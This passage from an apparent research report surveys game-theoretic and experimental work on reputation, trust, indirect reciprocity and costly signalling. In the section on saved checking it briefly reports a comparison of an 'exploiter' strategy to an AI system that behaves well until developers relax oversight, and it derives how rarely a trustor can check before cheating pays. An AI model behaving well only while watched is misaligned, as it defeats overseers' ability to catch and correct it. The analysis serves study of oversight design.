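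A newcomer has no reputation, so customers assume its first kettle will be shoddy and pay £6 for it. If it makes a good one anyway, it loses £4. From the next period it earns the 40p premium, an income stream worth exactly £4, so it breaks even. The low first price also keeps swindlers out. If newcomers could charge £8 at the start, anyone could sell one shoddy kettle for a £2 profit and vanish.

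Solow wanted to know the rate of return on social capital. In this model it is 10 per cent, the same as on any other investment. The established seller's 40p looks like pure profit to anyone who did not see the £4 loss that came first. The premiums that researchers have measured in real markets can mislead in the same way, because comparing established sellers with newcomers leaves out what the established sellers gave up to become established.

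Klein and Leffler describe another way the apparent profit disappears. If honest firms earn a premium, other firms will want to enter the market, but they cannot win customers by charging less, since buyers would take a low price as a sign of cheating. They compete instead by spending on things that would be worthless if the firm lost its customers, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral. Buyers who do not know a firm's costs can see the carpet and conclude that the firm has a lot to lose. Klein and Leffler explain advertising the same way, as evidence that the firm has spent money it can recover only through years of honest sales.

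The premium rises when buyers take longer to discover bad quality, or often miss it. Shapiro shows that if buyers notice with probability *q*, the premium becomes *r*/*q* times the difference in cost. If they notice only one shoddy kettle in two, the premium on the good kettle doubles to 80p, and if they notice one in six, it is £2.40. The premium is also higher when people buy less often. With an interest rate of 5 per cent a year and a £4 difference in cost, a product that people replace annually needs a premium of about 21p, and one that they replace every ten years needs about £2.60. A guarantee helps, but it may cover only the first year of a washing machine that the buyer expects to last for ten.

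The price premium that keeps a seller honest can grow larger than quality is worth to the buyer. Klein and Leffler expect this where buyers can make up for poor quality by buying more of the cheap product. They expect buyers to pay for assurance where buying more doesn't help, as with medicines. A premium also isn't always the best way to keep a seller honest. After reviewing the research on incomplete contracts, MacLeod concludes that performance pay and better courts would often produce more.

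The return can also be more customers rather than a higher price. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where people cannot judge quality perfectly even after using the product. Good firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

### The last round

All this assumes that another round is always likely. If everyone knows that the tenth round is the last, that round is like a single trust game, and a sensible trustor will not trust a selfish trustee in it. Good behaviour in round nine then earns nothing later, so the trustee will cheat in that round too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to the first, so no one ever trusts anyone. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm with a known closing date has this problem, and that no premium, however large, can solve it.

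They add that the argument fails if customers know that the firm will close some day but not when. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves the stronger result that even a very small doubt about whether both players know the number of rounds can make cooperation possible.

Doubt about a player's character can also give him a reason to honour trust. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a selfish player may behave well for most of a long game if the other player sees a small chance that he is cooperative by nature. Suppose that in a trust game a trustee serves a new customer each round, and each customer knows his full record. A customer who trusts him gains 10 if he honours the trust and loses 10 if he doesn't, so by Coleman's rule she needs at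 least an even chance of honest treatment. Suppose also that there is no discounting, and that 30 in every 100 trustees are honest by nature and the rest are selfish.

In the last round all the selfish trustees cheat, so the customer will trust only if the trustee is at least 50 per cent likely to be honest by nature. Consider the round before:

- If all 70 selfish trustees behaved well, the last customer would have learned nothing. She would still put the chance of honesty at 30 per cent and stay away, so the selfish trustees would have done better to take their 25 earlier.
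- If all 70 cheated, anyone with a clean record would have to be honest. A selfish trustee who had behaved well would then win the last customer's trust and make 10 + 25 = 35.

In the stable outcome, 40 of the 70 selfish trustees cheat the second-to-last customer, while the other 30 imitate the honest ones. That leaves 60 trustees with clean records, half of them honest, so the last customer is just willing to trust. She must do so only 60 per cent of the time, because if she trusted more often, every selfish trustee would wait to cheat her. The customer before her can also trust, because 60 of the 100 trustees treat that customer well.

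Each extra round halves the proportion of honest trustees needed, from a half in the last round to a quarter in the one before and an eighth in the one before that. In a game of 100 rounds, if one trustee in 100 is honest, all the others will behave well for the first 93 rounds. A selfish trustee earns 930 in those rounds and can expect another 25 from the end of the game, 955 in total. His reputation is valuable only because some trustees are honest. If customers knew that every trustee was selfish, he would earn nothing. An honest trustee can expect slightly less than a selfish one, about 954, because he never abuses trust at the end of the game.

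Kreps and colleagues proved their result for a prisoner's dilemma, a game like the two-sided donation game, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. One player thinks there is a small chance that her partner can only play Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying her previous move. If he defects without provocation, she knows that he is selfish, and they both defect until the end. A selfish partner would therefore gain a little by defecting early but lose all future cooperation, so he waits. She can foresee this, so cooperating is worthwhile for her even if she is fairly sure that he is selfish. Near the end, too little future cooperation remains to outweigh the gain from defecting, and he stops imitating Tit-for-Tat.

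There is also a limit on how long defection can last. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player loses 1. If there is a one in ten chance that one player is committed to Tit-for-Tat, nobody defects while more than 73 rounds remain, provided the players do not settle on a pattern that both could improve on. This limit is the same whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. It is also very conservative. When Tit-for-Tat is certain, the same formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although a sensible player would defect only in the last one.

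Even if she knows that he is selfish, he will keep pretending not to be as long as he is unsure whether she knows, and she will pretend to believe him. But if she is unsure only about how much he enjoys mutual cooperation in a single round, and he has no similar doubt about her, both defect throughout. If he does have a similar doubt, they may or may not cooperate.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in the laboratory and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

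### Reputations that fade

In these games, one bad act exposes a selfish player. Real customers often see only results, and because even a careful cook sometimes serves a bad meal, one bad meal doesn't prove that the cook was careless. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that even then, a selfish player cannot keep up a false reputation for ever.

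The model has one long-lived player, such as a restaurant, that serves a succession of customers who each visit once. Customers cannot see how careful the kitchen is, but they know every past result. The restaurant may be a committed type that is always careful, or a normal type that would save money by being careless if its customers did not find out.

Suppose that the normal restaurant also took care every night. A bad meal would then be equally likely from either type, so it would not change customers' opinion, and the normal restaurant would have no reason to take care. It must therefore be careless at least some of the time, and over many years the extra bad meals show customers which type it is. This simplest version of the argument assumes that customers' behaviour depends only on their current opinion of the restaurant. Cripps and colleagues extend the result to more complicated strategies.

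A long good record makes carelessness more tempting. If customers are 99.9 per cent sure that the restaurant is committed to careful cooking, and a bad meal comes from a careful kitchen 5 per cent of the time and from a careless one 10 per cent of the time, they are still 99.8 per cent sure after one bad meal. A single lapse barely harms the restaurant's reputation, so it allows itself another, and eventually the repeated lapses erode customers' confidence.

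The reputation is still worth something, even though it fades. In one of their examples, the restaurant earns 2 a night if it takes care and customers trust it, and 3 if it is careless and they trust it anyway. Suppose a good meal is 90 per cent likely from a careful kitchen and 30 per cent likely from a careless one. If customers know that the restaurant is the normal type, it can average at most about 1.83 a night, however patient it is. An earlier theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine implies that if customers see even a small chance that the restaurant is committed, it can average almost 2, provided it is patient enough. That average starts from opening night, long before the reputation fades. A restaurant that really is committed keeps its reputation, because its record goes on confirming that it takes care.

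Reputations can last if uncertainty about an agent's type keeps returning. Cripps and colleagues suggest models in which a firm's type changes from time to time. If a restaurant may get a new chef at any moment, diners never become so sure of its quality that they ignore a bad meal.

### Selling the name

An owner close to retirement is also in her last round, but Dasgupta suggested that she would stay honest so that she could sell the business for more. This incentive works best if customers can see who is buying. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied firms whose only asset is their name and whose customers do not notice a change of owner. Names have a price in this model even if everyone knows when trading will end. But there is no stable outcome in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, customers would treat a good name as proof of quality and pay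 more, so bad firms would want to buy good names too.

A firm's name can still be informative when bad firms own some of the good names. In a later model, Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, which gives the current owner a reason to perform well.

It is doubtful that this solves the last-round problem. Filipovich (2000) asked whether the chance to sell a name would stop owners cheating towards the end, and found that in the economies he modelled it did not improve the quality buyers received and sometimes made it worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that high-quality sellers were more likely to find a buyer for their trademark when they retired, but that the trade in names could reduce what their reputation earned them while they were still working.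 Customers have less reason to pay extra for a good name if it may recently have been sold to someone they know nothing about.

### Saved checking

Trust also saves the effort of supervision. A shopkeeper who trusts her wholesaler does not count every crate. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trusting a partner as checking on it less often. This definition lets an observer measure trust without knowing what the trustor is thinking, though this report treats less checking as a result of trust.

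They simulated a population of 100 players who met in pairs for about 50 rounds each and tended to copy whoever was doing well. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 a round and mutual defection 0. Finding out what the partner had done in a round cost 0.25 in most of the runs. There were five strategies:

- Two never checked. One always cooperated and the other always defected.
- Tit-for-Tat checked every round and copied the partner's last move.
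- The trusting strategy began as Tit-for-Tat. Once it had seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperated without looking three times out of four and checked the rest of the time. If it caught a defection, it went back to Tit-for-Tat for good.
- The exploiter cooperated until it had earned this trust, and then always defected.

When its partner cooperates steadily, Tit-for-Tat makes 50 checks, which reduce its score from a possible 50 points to 37.5. The trusting strategy makes about 15 checks and scores about 46 points.

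This saving goes to the trustor. The trustee gains mainly because partners who cannot check constantly might otherwise not cooperate with it. A trustor might also offer better terms to someone who needs little supervision, but the model has no prices and the players do not choose their partners.

Whether trust increased cooperation depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where players are always tempted to defect, adding the trusting strategy and the exploiter raised cooperation at every checking cost that Perret and colleagues tried. The trusting strategy was the most common of the five at intermediate costs. At very high costs, constant defection was the most common, although the trusting strategy persisted.

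The effect was small in two milder games. In the snowdrift game, a driver does best if the other driver clears the road, but would rather clear it alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, a player does best by cooperating if the partner does too, but risks cooperating alone. Trust was fairly common in both games, but so were players who cooperated unconditionally and never checked on their partners, and these players kept cooperation going without trust.

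Trust was more useful when players made mistakes. If one Tit-for-Tat player defects by accident, the other retaliates and cooperation breaks down. A trusting player often fails to notice the accident, so the two keep cooperating. When there were errors, trust increased cooperation in all three games, and in the prisoner's dilemma it helped most when players made mistakes in 2 or 3 per cent of their moves. The trustee benefits directly, because an accidental defection is less likely to end cooperation.

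*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) presents an earlier model by the same group, which covers only the prisoner's dilemma. This kind of trust did best in long relationships with moderate stakes, which suggests that people will rely on it in such relationships. If a deal is worth millions, checking costs little by comparison. Perret and colleagues also cite a little evidence from people. In a trust-game experiment, investors checked less when they had to pay for it, and less often in later rounds.

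Less checking also lets an exploiter gain more. A partner that checks 25 per cent of the time catches the exploiter after about four rounds of abuse, but if it checks 4 per cent of the time, the abuse lasts about 21 rounds on average in a 50-round game. When Perret and colleagues reduced the checking rate from 25 to 4 per cent, cooperation rose in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt but fell in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because longer abuse does the most damage where the temptation to exploit is greatest. They compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well only until its developers relax their oversight.

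Their players could not adjust to this danger, because the checking rate was fixed and a partner who lost their trust could never regain it. The first example in this section gives a rough limit on how far a trustor can safely reduce its checks. If only its own checks reveal an abuse, the checking rate is the *q* of that example, and with δ at 0.9 the trustor can check as rarely as one round in six. If it checks less often than that, a selfish trustee will gain more by cheating, even if it has been honest for years.

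## Why would strangers reward someone for helping others?

The woman who drove her neighbour to hospital can reasonably expect a favour from the neighbour. It is harder to see why anyone else on the street should do something for her. Customers can punish a cheat by shopping elsewhere, usually with little trouble or expense. But rewarding a kind stranger takes time or money, and a selfish person would rather admire the kindness without rewarding it.

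The biologist Richard Alexander named this pattern indirect reciprocity. An agent helps one person, and somebody else later helps the agent. He thought moral systems grew out of it. Theorists study it with the donation game. If the cost (*c* = 1) and benefit (*b* = 3) are the same as before and the recipient cannot repay the helper, a theory has to explain how she gets her 1 back and why other people are willing to provide it.

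### Image scoring

In an early model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, people passed help round a ring until it came back to the person who started it. This worked only if the ring was small and lasted a long time. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) replaced the ring with a public record. Every player has an image score that starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player also has a threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high.

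They simulated 100 players with different thresholds. Each player took part in two or three encounters on average and then left offspring in proportion to its winnings. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of 0, which meant helping anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

A simpler version of the model shows why helping benefits the helper. A player's image is good or bad, depending only on what she did the last time she could give. "Discriminators" help people with a good image and people they know nothing about. Let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's image, and suppose that everyone else is a discriminator. A player who refuses to help saves 1. On average, she will be a recipient once before she can repair her image by giving. With probability *q*, the donor she meets knows that she refused, and she misses a gift worth 3. Her expected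 loss from refusing is therefore 3*q*, so she does better by helping if *q* is more than one third. In general, *q* must be greater than *c*/*b*.

The players also have to interact often enough to collect their rewards. Nowak and Sigmund showed that the average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*), where a player is either a donor or a recipient in each round.

| Chance *q* that a donor knows the recipient's image | Long-run gain from one gift (3*q* − 1) | Average rounds needed |
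|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | more than 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | more than 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | more than 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | more than 11 |
| 1/3 | 0 | no number is enough |

The gain shrinks faster than *q* because the gift costs the same whatever *q* is. When *q* falls from 1 to 0.5, the gain falls by three quarters.

The same ratio sets how patient players must be to keep helping one another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses selfish players who alternate between giving and receiving, always with new partners, in a game with no known end. If everyone sees every act, or if recipients truthfully tell everyone what the donor did, the players can sustain helping as long as their discount factor, a measure of patience, is at least *c*/*b*. If only the donor and the recipient know, a selfish player never gains by helping, however patient the players are. Even with gossip, a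 population in which everybody refuses to help is also stable.

When Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional mutations, cooperation kept rising and collapsing. Discriminators drove out players who never helped. Once nearly everyone had a good image, players who helped unconditionally did just as well as discriminators, so their numbers could rise by chance. Players who never helped could then exploit them and take over again. Cooperative populations lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers. This complicates the case for helping everyone, because unconditional help removes other people's selfish reason to be helpful.

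### Whom did she refuse?

Image scoring explains why people would help in order to be rewarded, but not why anyone would withhold the reward from a cheat. Nowak and Sigmund noticed that a discriminator who refuses a player with a bad score lowers her own score. She saves 1 by refusing him, but others see only that she refused, so she can expect to lose 3*q* later. A selfish player should therefore help cheats too, and if everyone did, cheating would carry no penalty.

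Accidents make the problem worse. Suppose that all the players are discriminators who know one another's last act, but 2 per cent of intended gifts fail. Someone who forgets to help gets a bad image. The next donor refuses him and gets a bad image for it, so somebody refuses her in turn. Each refusal leads to one more on average, new accidents keep adding to them, and eventually nobody helps. Cooperation survives better when donors know less. If they know nine images in ten, about 83 per cent of players still give, and if they know only half, about 96 per cent do. More information about what people did can therefore reduce cooperation when it leaves out why they did it.

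The economist Robert Sugden had already described a remedy in 1986. In his scheme, a player loses good *standing* only by refusing someone who is in good standing, so refusing a cheat does no harm. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched more systematically. They considered every rule that judges a donor by what she did, the recipient's reputation and her own reputation, and identified eight especially successful ones, now known as the "leading eight". Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, set out what the eight have in common:

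| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Verdict if she helps | Verdict if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | varies | good |
| Bad | Good | good | bad |
| Bad | Bad | varies | varies |

Five of the eight verdicts are fixed. The other three can each be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms.

Under any of these norms, a player in good standing who refuses a cheat saves 1 and keeps her reputation, so she has a selfish reason to discriminate. An accidental failure to help also no longer damages other players' reputations. The man who forgot to help may miss a gift or two, but the people who refuse him stay in good standing, and he recovers his own by helping someone in good standing. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained a program only to increase its own earnings, and it learned to help selectively when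 its partners judged it by norms of this kind.

The verdicts that differ among the eight norms matter most to a kind agent. Under "simple standing", a good person who helps a cheat keeps her good standing, but under "stern judging" she loses it. None of the eight rewards a donor in good standing more for helping a bad recipient than for refusing. Indirect reciprocity therefore rewards benevolence towards people who are thought to deserve it, not benevolence in general.

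*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out which norms can resist invasion by any rival strategy when players make mistakes. Its conditions reproduce the leading eight norms and extend to games in which players can also give up some of their own payoff to punish others. But they apply only when everybody shares the same opinion of each player.

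### When people disagree

Suppose Eva refuses to help Felix because she thinks he is a cheat. Gita agrees about Felix, so she thinks well of Eva. Hugo thinks Felix is honest, so he thinks badly of Eva. Gita and Hugo, who at first disagreed only about Felix, now disagree about Eva too.

Stern judging suffers badly from this. Under that norm, even if Gita and Hugo both see correctly what Eva did, they will agree about her only if they already agree about Felix. Old disagreements therefore carry over into new judgements, and misperceptions add more. Suppose that everyone watches every act, that each observer gets 2 per cent of the verdicts wrong, and that they never compare notes. Two observers who start in complete agreement will agree about 72 per cent of people after ten rounds of judgement and 54 per cent after thirty. Eventually they will agree about only half, as they would by chance.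 By then, someone who follows the norm scrupulously is in good standing with half the population, the same share as someone who never helps, so helping still lowers a person's payoff by 1 but no longer brings any benefit.

Simple standing is more lenient because it always counts helping as good. But this gives unconditional helpers a better reputation than people who refuse to help cheats, since some observer will usually think a refusal was unjust. Unconditional helpers can then spread, and players who never help can spread after them.

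In 2018 Christian Hilbe and others simulated the leading eight norms in populations where people held private opinions and sometimes misperceived what others did. Most of the norms were no longer stable. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) developed a way to analyse who thinks well of whom in such a population, and used it to test each norm against people who always help and people who never do. They still described the stability of cooperation under private opinions as an open question. Gossip may solve part of the problem, because people who talk often can settle their disagreements about someone before they act on them. A good reputation is safer when everyone shares the same opinion of a person, even if that opinion is occasionally wrong.

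### What people did when money was at stake

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (2000), Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski put 79 students into eight groups and gave them repeated chances to donate money to one another. Recipients could not repay their donors directly, but donors could see what each recipient had done in earlier rounds. Donors gave more often to people who had been generous to others.

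*The long-term benefits of human generosity in indirect reciprocity* (Wedekind and Braithwaite, 2002) examined whether the rewards strangers give for generosity cover its cost. In the study, 114 students played an indirect reciprocity game for money, then a game in which partners could repay each other. Generous players lost money at first but gained in the long run, because third parties rewarded their reputation. They also had an advantage in the second game, which Wedekind and Braithwaite cautiously attributed to trust. This is consistent with reputation working like capital, since players earned it in one setting and used it in another.

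In a game where everybody's record is public, a gift to a generous person could be a sincere reward or an attempt to improve the donor's own reputation. Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher separated these motives in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009). At any time, only half their players could build a reputation. The other half had nothing to gain from giving, so if they favoured recipients with good records, they must have wanted to reward generosity for its own sake.

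Some players did reward others for helping, but the chance to build a reputation seemed to influence players at least as much as the wish to reward others. Players who helped strategically earned more than those who did not, while players who rewarded other people's good records earned less than those who did not. These results do not contradict Wedekind and Braithwaite's, since a player whose own gifts are always public improves her reputation whenever she rewards someone. But they do suggest that a calculating player can profit from rewards that fair-minded people give at their own expense, some of which would disappear if everyone calculated.

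It is also doubtful that people judge one another by a rule as subtle as standing. In an experiment published in 2001, Milinski and others secretly instructed one player in each group always to refuse to help. Under a standing rule, students who refused to help this player should have kept their good names, but other students seemed to hold it against them, as image scoring predicts. One likely reason is that standing demands more memory, since an observer judging a refusal has to remember what the recipient had done before, and perhaps to whom.

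A benevolent agent may do better when observers judge by simpler rules. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), in *Donors to charity gain in both indirect reciprocity and political reputation*, found that students who donated to charity in public received more from their own group and did better in its elections. People seem to treat a gift to charity as evidence of good character. Stern judging, which counts helping a defector as bad, would count the same gift against the donor, because the distant poor receive and never give, which looks like defection in a donation game.

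### Mixed company

In all these games, a donor helps one recipient at a time, so she can help a good person without helping a cheat. But when neighbours share the cost of a new street lamp, those who don't pay benefit too. Wei and colleagues studied groups of three in which each player can put 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor *R* and shared equally among all three. If *R* is 2 and everyone contributes, each player ends 1 ahead. But each contribution of 1 returns only 2/3 to each player, including the contributor, so she would be 1/3 better off keeping her money, whatever the others do.

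They tested all 262,144 possible combinations of a norm and a strategy, assuming that everyone shares the same opinions and that each type of error happens 2 per cent of the time. With *R* at 2, they found 656 cooperative combinations that no other strategy could invade. When they reduced *R* to 1.1, only 128 were left. These also produced the highest payoffs, more than 90 per cent of what perfect cooperation would earn.

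Wei and colleagues summarise what the 128 have in common as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute when both their partners are in good standing, and lose their own good standing if they refuse. When exactly one partner is in bad standing, a good player does not contribute and remains in good standing. The remaining seven verdicts can go either way, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The same rule was the most successful in groups of four.

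There is good reason to stop contributing because of one person, even if it seems harsh. When defectors are rare, a defector's two partners are nearly always in good standing, and if they keep contributing, he can benefit at their expense indefinitely. A player hardly ever has two partners in bad standing while cooperation lasts, so the norm's rule for that case makes little difference.

Suppose Eva and Gita are in good standing and Felix is not. Eva and Gita do not contribute. Under the stable strategies, Felix should contribute, because both his partners are in good standing. If he does, he loses 1/3, Eva and Gita gain 2/3 each, and he regains his good standing. If he refuses, all three get nothing.

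Now suppose Eva is too kind to hold back and contributes even though Felix never will. She loses 1/3, while Felix and Gita each gain 2/3. Her reputation depends on one of the seven verdicts that vary between the norms, so she stays in good standing under 64 norms and loses it under the other 64. Her kindness never earns her a better reputation than holding back would have.

The rule also hurts Gita, who loses the benefits of cooperation through no fault of her own. If one person in ten is in bad standing, a player will have at least one bad partner 19 per cent of the time in a group of three and 27 per cent of the time in a group of four. A benevolent agent can therefore gain a lot from being able to choose its partners.

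Under 12 of the 128 combinations, cooperation can also collapse. If too few people are in good standing, almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation and nobody contributes. This happens when people in bad standing have little or no chance to redeem themselves. Wei and colleagues recommend second chances and fewer unfounded accusations. In a case they examined closely, the collapse occurred only when observers gave undeserved bad verdicts more than about 20 times as often as undeserved good ones.

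### How accurate the news has to be

Nowak and Sigmund also ran simulations in which only about ten randomly chosen players saw each act. In populations of 20, where that was half the players, an average of 90 per cent of players used cooperative strategies. That share fell to 47 per cent in populations of 50 and 18 per cent in populations of 100. Each act of help gave the recipient ten times what the donor gave up, but even such help went unrewarded when too few players knew of it. In a related set of runs, players could stop helping once their own score was high enough. The most common strategy stopped at a score of 1 when everyone saw every act, but at 4 when only some players did, because players need to help more when others miss some of their good deeds.

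People can learn from gossip how generous someone is, without having watched them. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007), 14 groups of nine students played a giving game in which they could write short comments about one another. According to MindBlog's *facts are no match for gossip* (2007), donors gave more readily to a partner described as a "generous player" and less readily to one described as a "nasty miser". Most of the comments that players passed on were accurate.

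But gossip also influenced donors who could see the partner's full record. Praise persuaded some of them to help a consistently mean player, and malicious comments turned some against a generous one. Ralf Sommerfeld, the lead author, said that someone who already has all the facts should not rationally care so much about other people's opinions. Gossip increases cooperation only when it is meant to help others, according to *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*.

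The donation game gives a rough idea of how much false reports reduce the benefit of helping. Suppose that news of an act reaches the next donor with probability *q* and is correct with probability *a*. A false report can deprive a helper of her reward or bring a refuser one, so the expected benefit of helping falls from *bq* to *bq*(2*a* − 1). If the benefit *b* is 3 and *q* is 0.8, a gift that costs 1 brings a net gain of 1.4 when every report is true and 0.92 when nine in ten are. When only seven in ten are true, the helper loses 0.04, even though news of her act usually reaches the next donor and most reports are correct.

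False accusations are worse for cooperation than false praise. In Wei and colleagues' groups of three, under the 128 best combinations, each percentage point of false accusations reduces everyone's payoff by about two points, and each percentage point of accidental failures to contribute reduces it by about three. False praise hardly affects the payoff directly. It makes free riding easier, but it can also help a population recover when almost everyone has a bad reputation. At the error rates in the main runs, accidental failures and false accusations together leave players with about a tenth less than they would have earned from perfect cooperation.

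## Does generosity attract better partners, and must it be sincere?

Indirect reciprocity needs delicate rules about who deserves help because rewarding a stranger's kindness requires a sacrifice. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that no sacrifice need be involved in partner choice, the freedom to select whom to deal with and to leave a bad partner. A man who wants to share an allotment has to pick somebody, and if he picks the woman who drove her neighbour to hospital, he does so for his own benefit. A helper can regain what she gave up simply because observers pick her for a partnership that benefits both sides.

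### Competing to be chosen

In *Competitive altruism*, Roberts (1998) argued that generosity can escalate when some people are more generous than others and everyone can choose partners. To be chosen, a person then has to be more generous than the other candidates, which *Biological trade and markets* describes as competing to be the "best Samaritan" on the block.

This competition can use up the reward. Suppose that Eva and Gita both want to go into business with Ines, and that the partnership is worth 10 to whichever of them she picks. Ines will pick the one who has given more to local causes, and the loser does not get her money back. Economists call this an all-pay auction. If both women care only about money, then in the stable outcome each varies her gift unpredictably and gives 5 on average. Together they give away an average of 10, the full value of the partnership, so neither can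 expect a profit.

Now suppose that Eva likes giving, so each pound she gives away feels like a loss of only 50p. Gita finds it harder to compete and gives nothing half the time. Eva still gives £5 on average but wins three times in four, so she makes an average of £2.50, while Gita still makes nothing. In this example, competition removes the profit from giving for people who give only for the return, but not for someone who partly enjoys giving.

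### Generosity as a costly signal

Ines may care about the gifts because she can learn about the giver from them. Suppose that being chosen is worth 10, and that a trustworthy person loses 4 by helping while an exploitative one loses 12. If helping gets them chosen, the trustworthy person gains 6 overall, while the exploiter would lose 2. Only the trustworthy person helps, so an observer who picks helpers picks trustworthy partners. If the exploiter lost only 9 by helping, he would help too, and observers would learn nothing from seeing someone help.

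Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, worked out when such a signal stays honest in a group. Let *s* be the value of one alliance to the person chosen and *p* the share of members who have the quality that others are looking for. Helping costs *c* for people who have the quality and *c*′ for people who lack it. Each member picks one ally from among the helpers, so if only people with the quality help, each helper attracts 1/*p* allies on average. The signal is honest when

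*c*′ > *s*/*p* > *c*

The prize of 10 could consist of two alliances worth 5 each, in a group where half the members are trustworthy. If only 40 per cent were trustworthy, each helper would attract 2.5 allies worth 12.5 in total, and exploiters, who lose 12 by helping, would gain from helping too. Generosity is therefore least reliable as a sign of trustworthiness where trustworthy people are scarce, which is where observers most need such a sign. Even when the condition holds, another stable outcome is possible, in which nobody helps and nobody looks for helpers.

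Helping isn't obviously harder for an exploiter than for a sincere person, since a drive to the hospital uses the same petrol whoever is driving. Gintis and colleagues were mainly concerned with generosity as a signal of ability. A skilled hunter can feed the camp with less effort than an unskilled one, so his generosity is evidence of skill rather than goodwill. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) explain in *Cooperating to show that you care* that a signal can also stay honest if sincere people *gain* more from it. Suppose everyone who helps gives up 7 points. A faithful partner then earns 2 points a month for ten months, or 20 in total. An exploiter takes 5 in the first month, and his partner leaves. Helping would therefore leave the faithful partner 13 points better off and the exploiter 2 points worse off.

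*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) presents a model in which generosity signals patience. Patient people are more willing to give something up now to win trust later, and more willing to honour that trust once they have it. Observers who choose generous partners therefore get reliable ones, even if the generosity isn't motivated by kindness.

In both models, the signal works even if it helps nobody. A man can prove his strength by brawling, or his wealth by destroying his possessions, as the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest did at some of their competitive feasts. Gintis and colleagues suggest several reasons why helpful signals might still prevail over harmful or wasteful ones. People who are generous in public may be generous to their allies too. Other things being equal, people may prefer an ally who has already helped them. Giving away food also draws a large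 audience for the signal.

### What happens when people can choose

Barclay and Willer (2007) tested the idea with money in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*. Their method is described in a later study of apes, *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*. Two players each gave between $0 and $10, and the experimenters doubled the gifts. A third player then joined one of the two for another game. In one condition, the pairing was random and the third player knew nothing about the gifts. In another, he knew about the gifts but could not choose his partner. In the last, he knew and could choose. This design distinguishes giving to look good from giving to be chosen as a partner.

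Barclay and Willer found that players competed to be more generous when generosity could get them chosen, and that newcomers chose the most generous players more often. They also found evidence that observers became more sceptical when a dishonest giver had more to gain. They concluded that public generosity can signal an intention to cooperate, and that people sometimes fake this signal.

*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022) reports a larger online experiment with 2,253 people. One player split 50 cents with a recipient, either evenly or 45 to 5. Some onlookers then decided how much of their own 50 cents to spend compensating a recipient who got only 5, while others could spend money punishing the unfair player instead. A chooser with 30 cents then played a trust game with one of two onlookers, and the experimenters tripled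 whatever he sent.

When two onlookers had spent different amounts on helping, choosers preferred the more generous one in 63 of 65 cases. This was sensible, because onlookers who had spent more on helping also returned a larger share in the trust game. When the spending was on punishment, choosers picked the bigger spender in only 36 of 56 cases. Unlike refusing to punish, refusing to help was a bad sign about a potential partner.

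On average, choosers in the trust game sent 18 cents, which was tripled to 54, and onlookers returned about a third and kept about 36 cents. Onlookers who could help spent an average of 16 cents doing so. An onlooker who spent that much and was chosen because of it came out roughly 20 cents ahead, while one who spent the same and wasn't chosen got nothing back.

Generosity was profitable because it helped onlookers get chosen. It also brought them slightly better terms, but these alone did not cover its cost. An onlooker who spent 10 cents more received about 3 cents more from the chooser. That amount was tripled, and she kept about 6 cents after returning a third.

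Batistoni and colleagues did not find the escalation that Roberts predicted. Onlookers spent about 5 cents more when a future partner would see their decision, and about 8 cents more when the partner could also choose between them. The 3-cent difference could easily be due to chance. One possible reason for the lack of escalation is that the chosen player might receive nothing from the chooser, whereas the chosen player in Barclay and Willer's experiment was sure of getting new money. Many participants also misunderstood the game, and half of the choosers who were tested failed at least one question about it.

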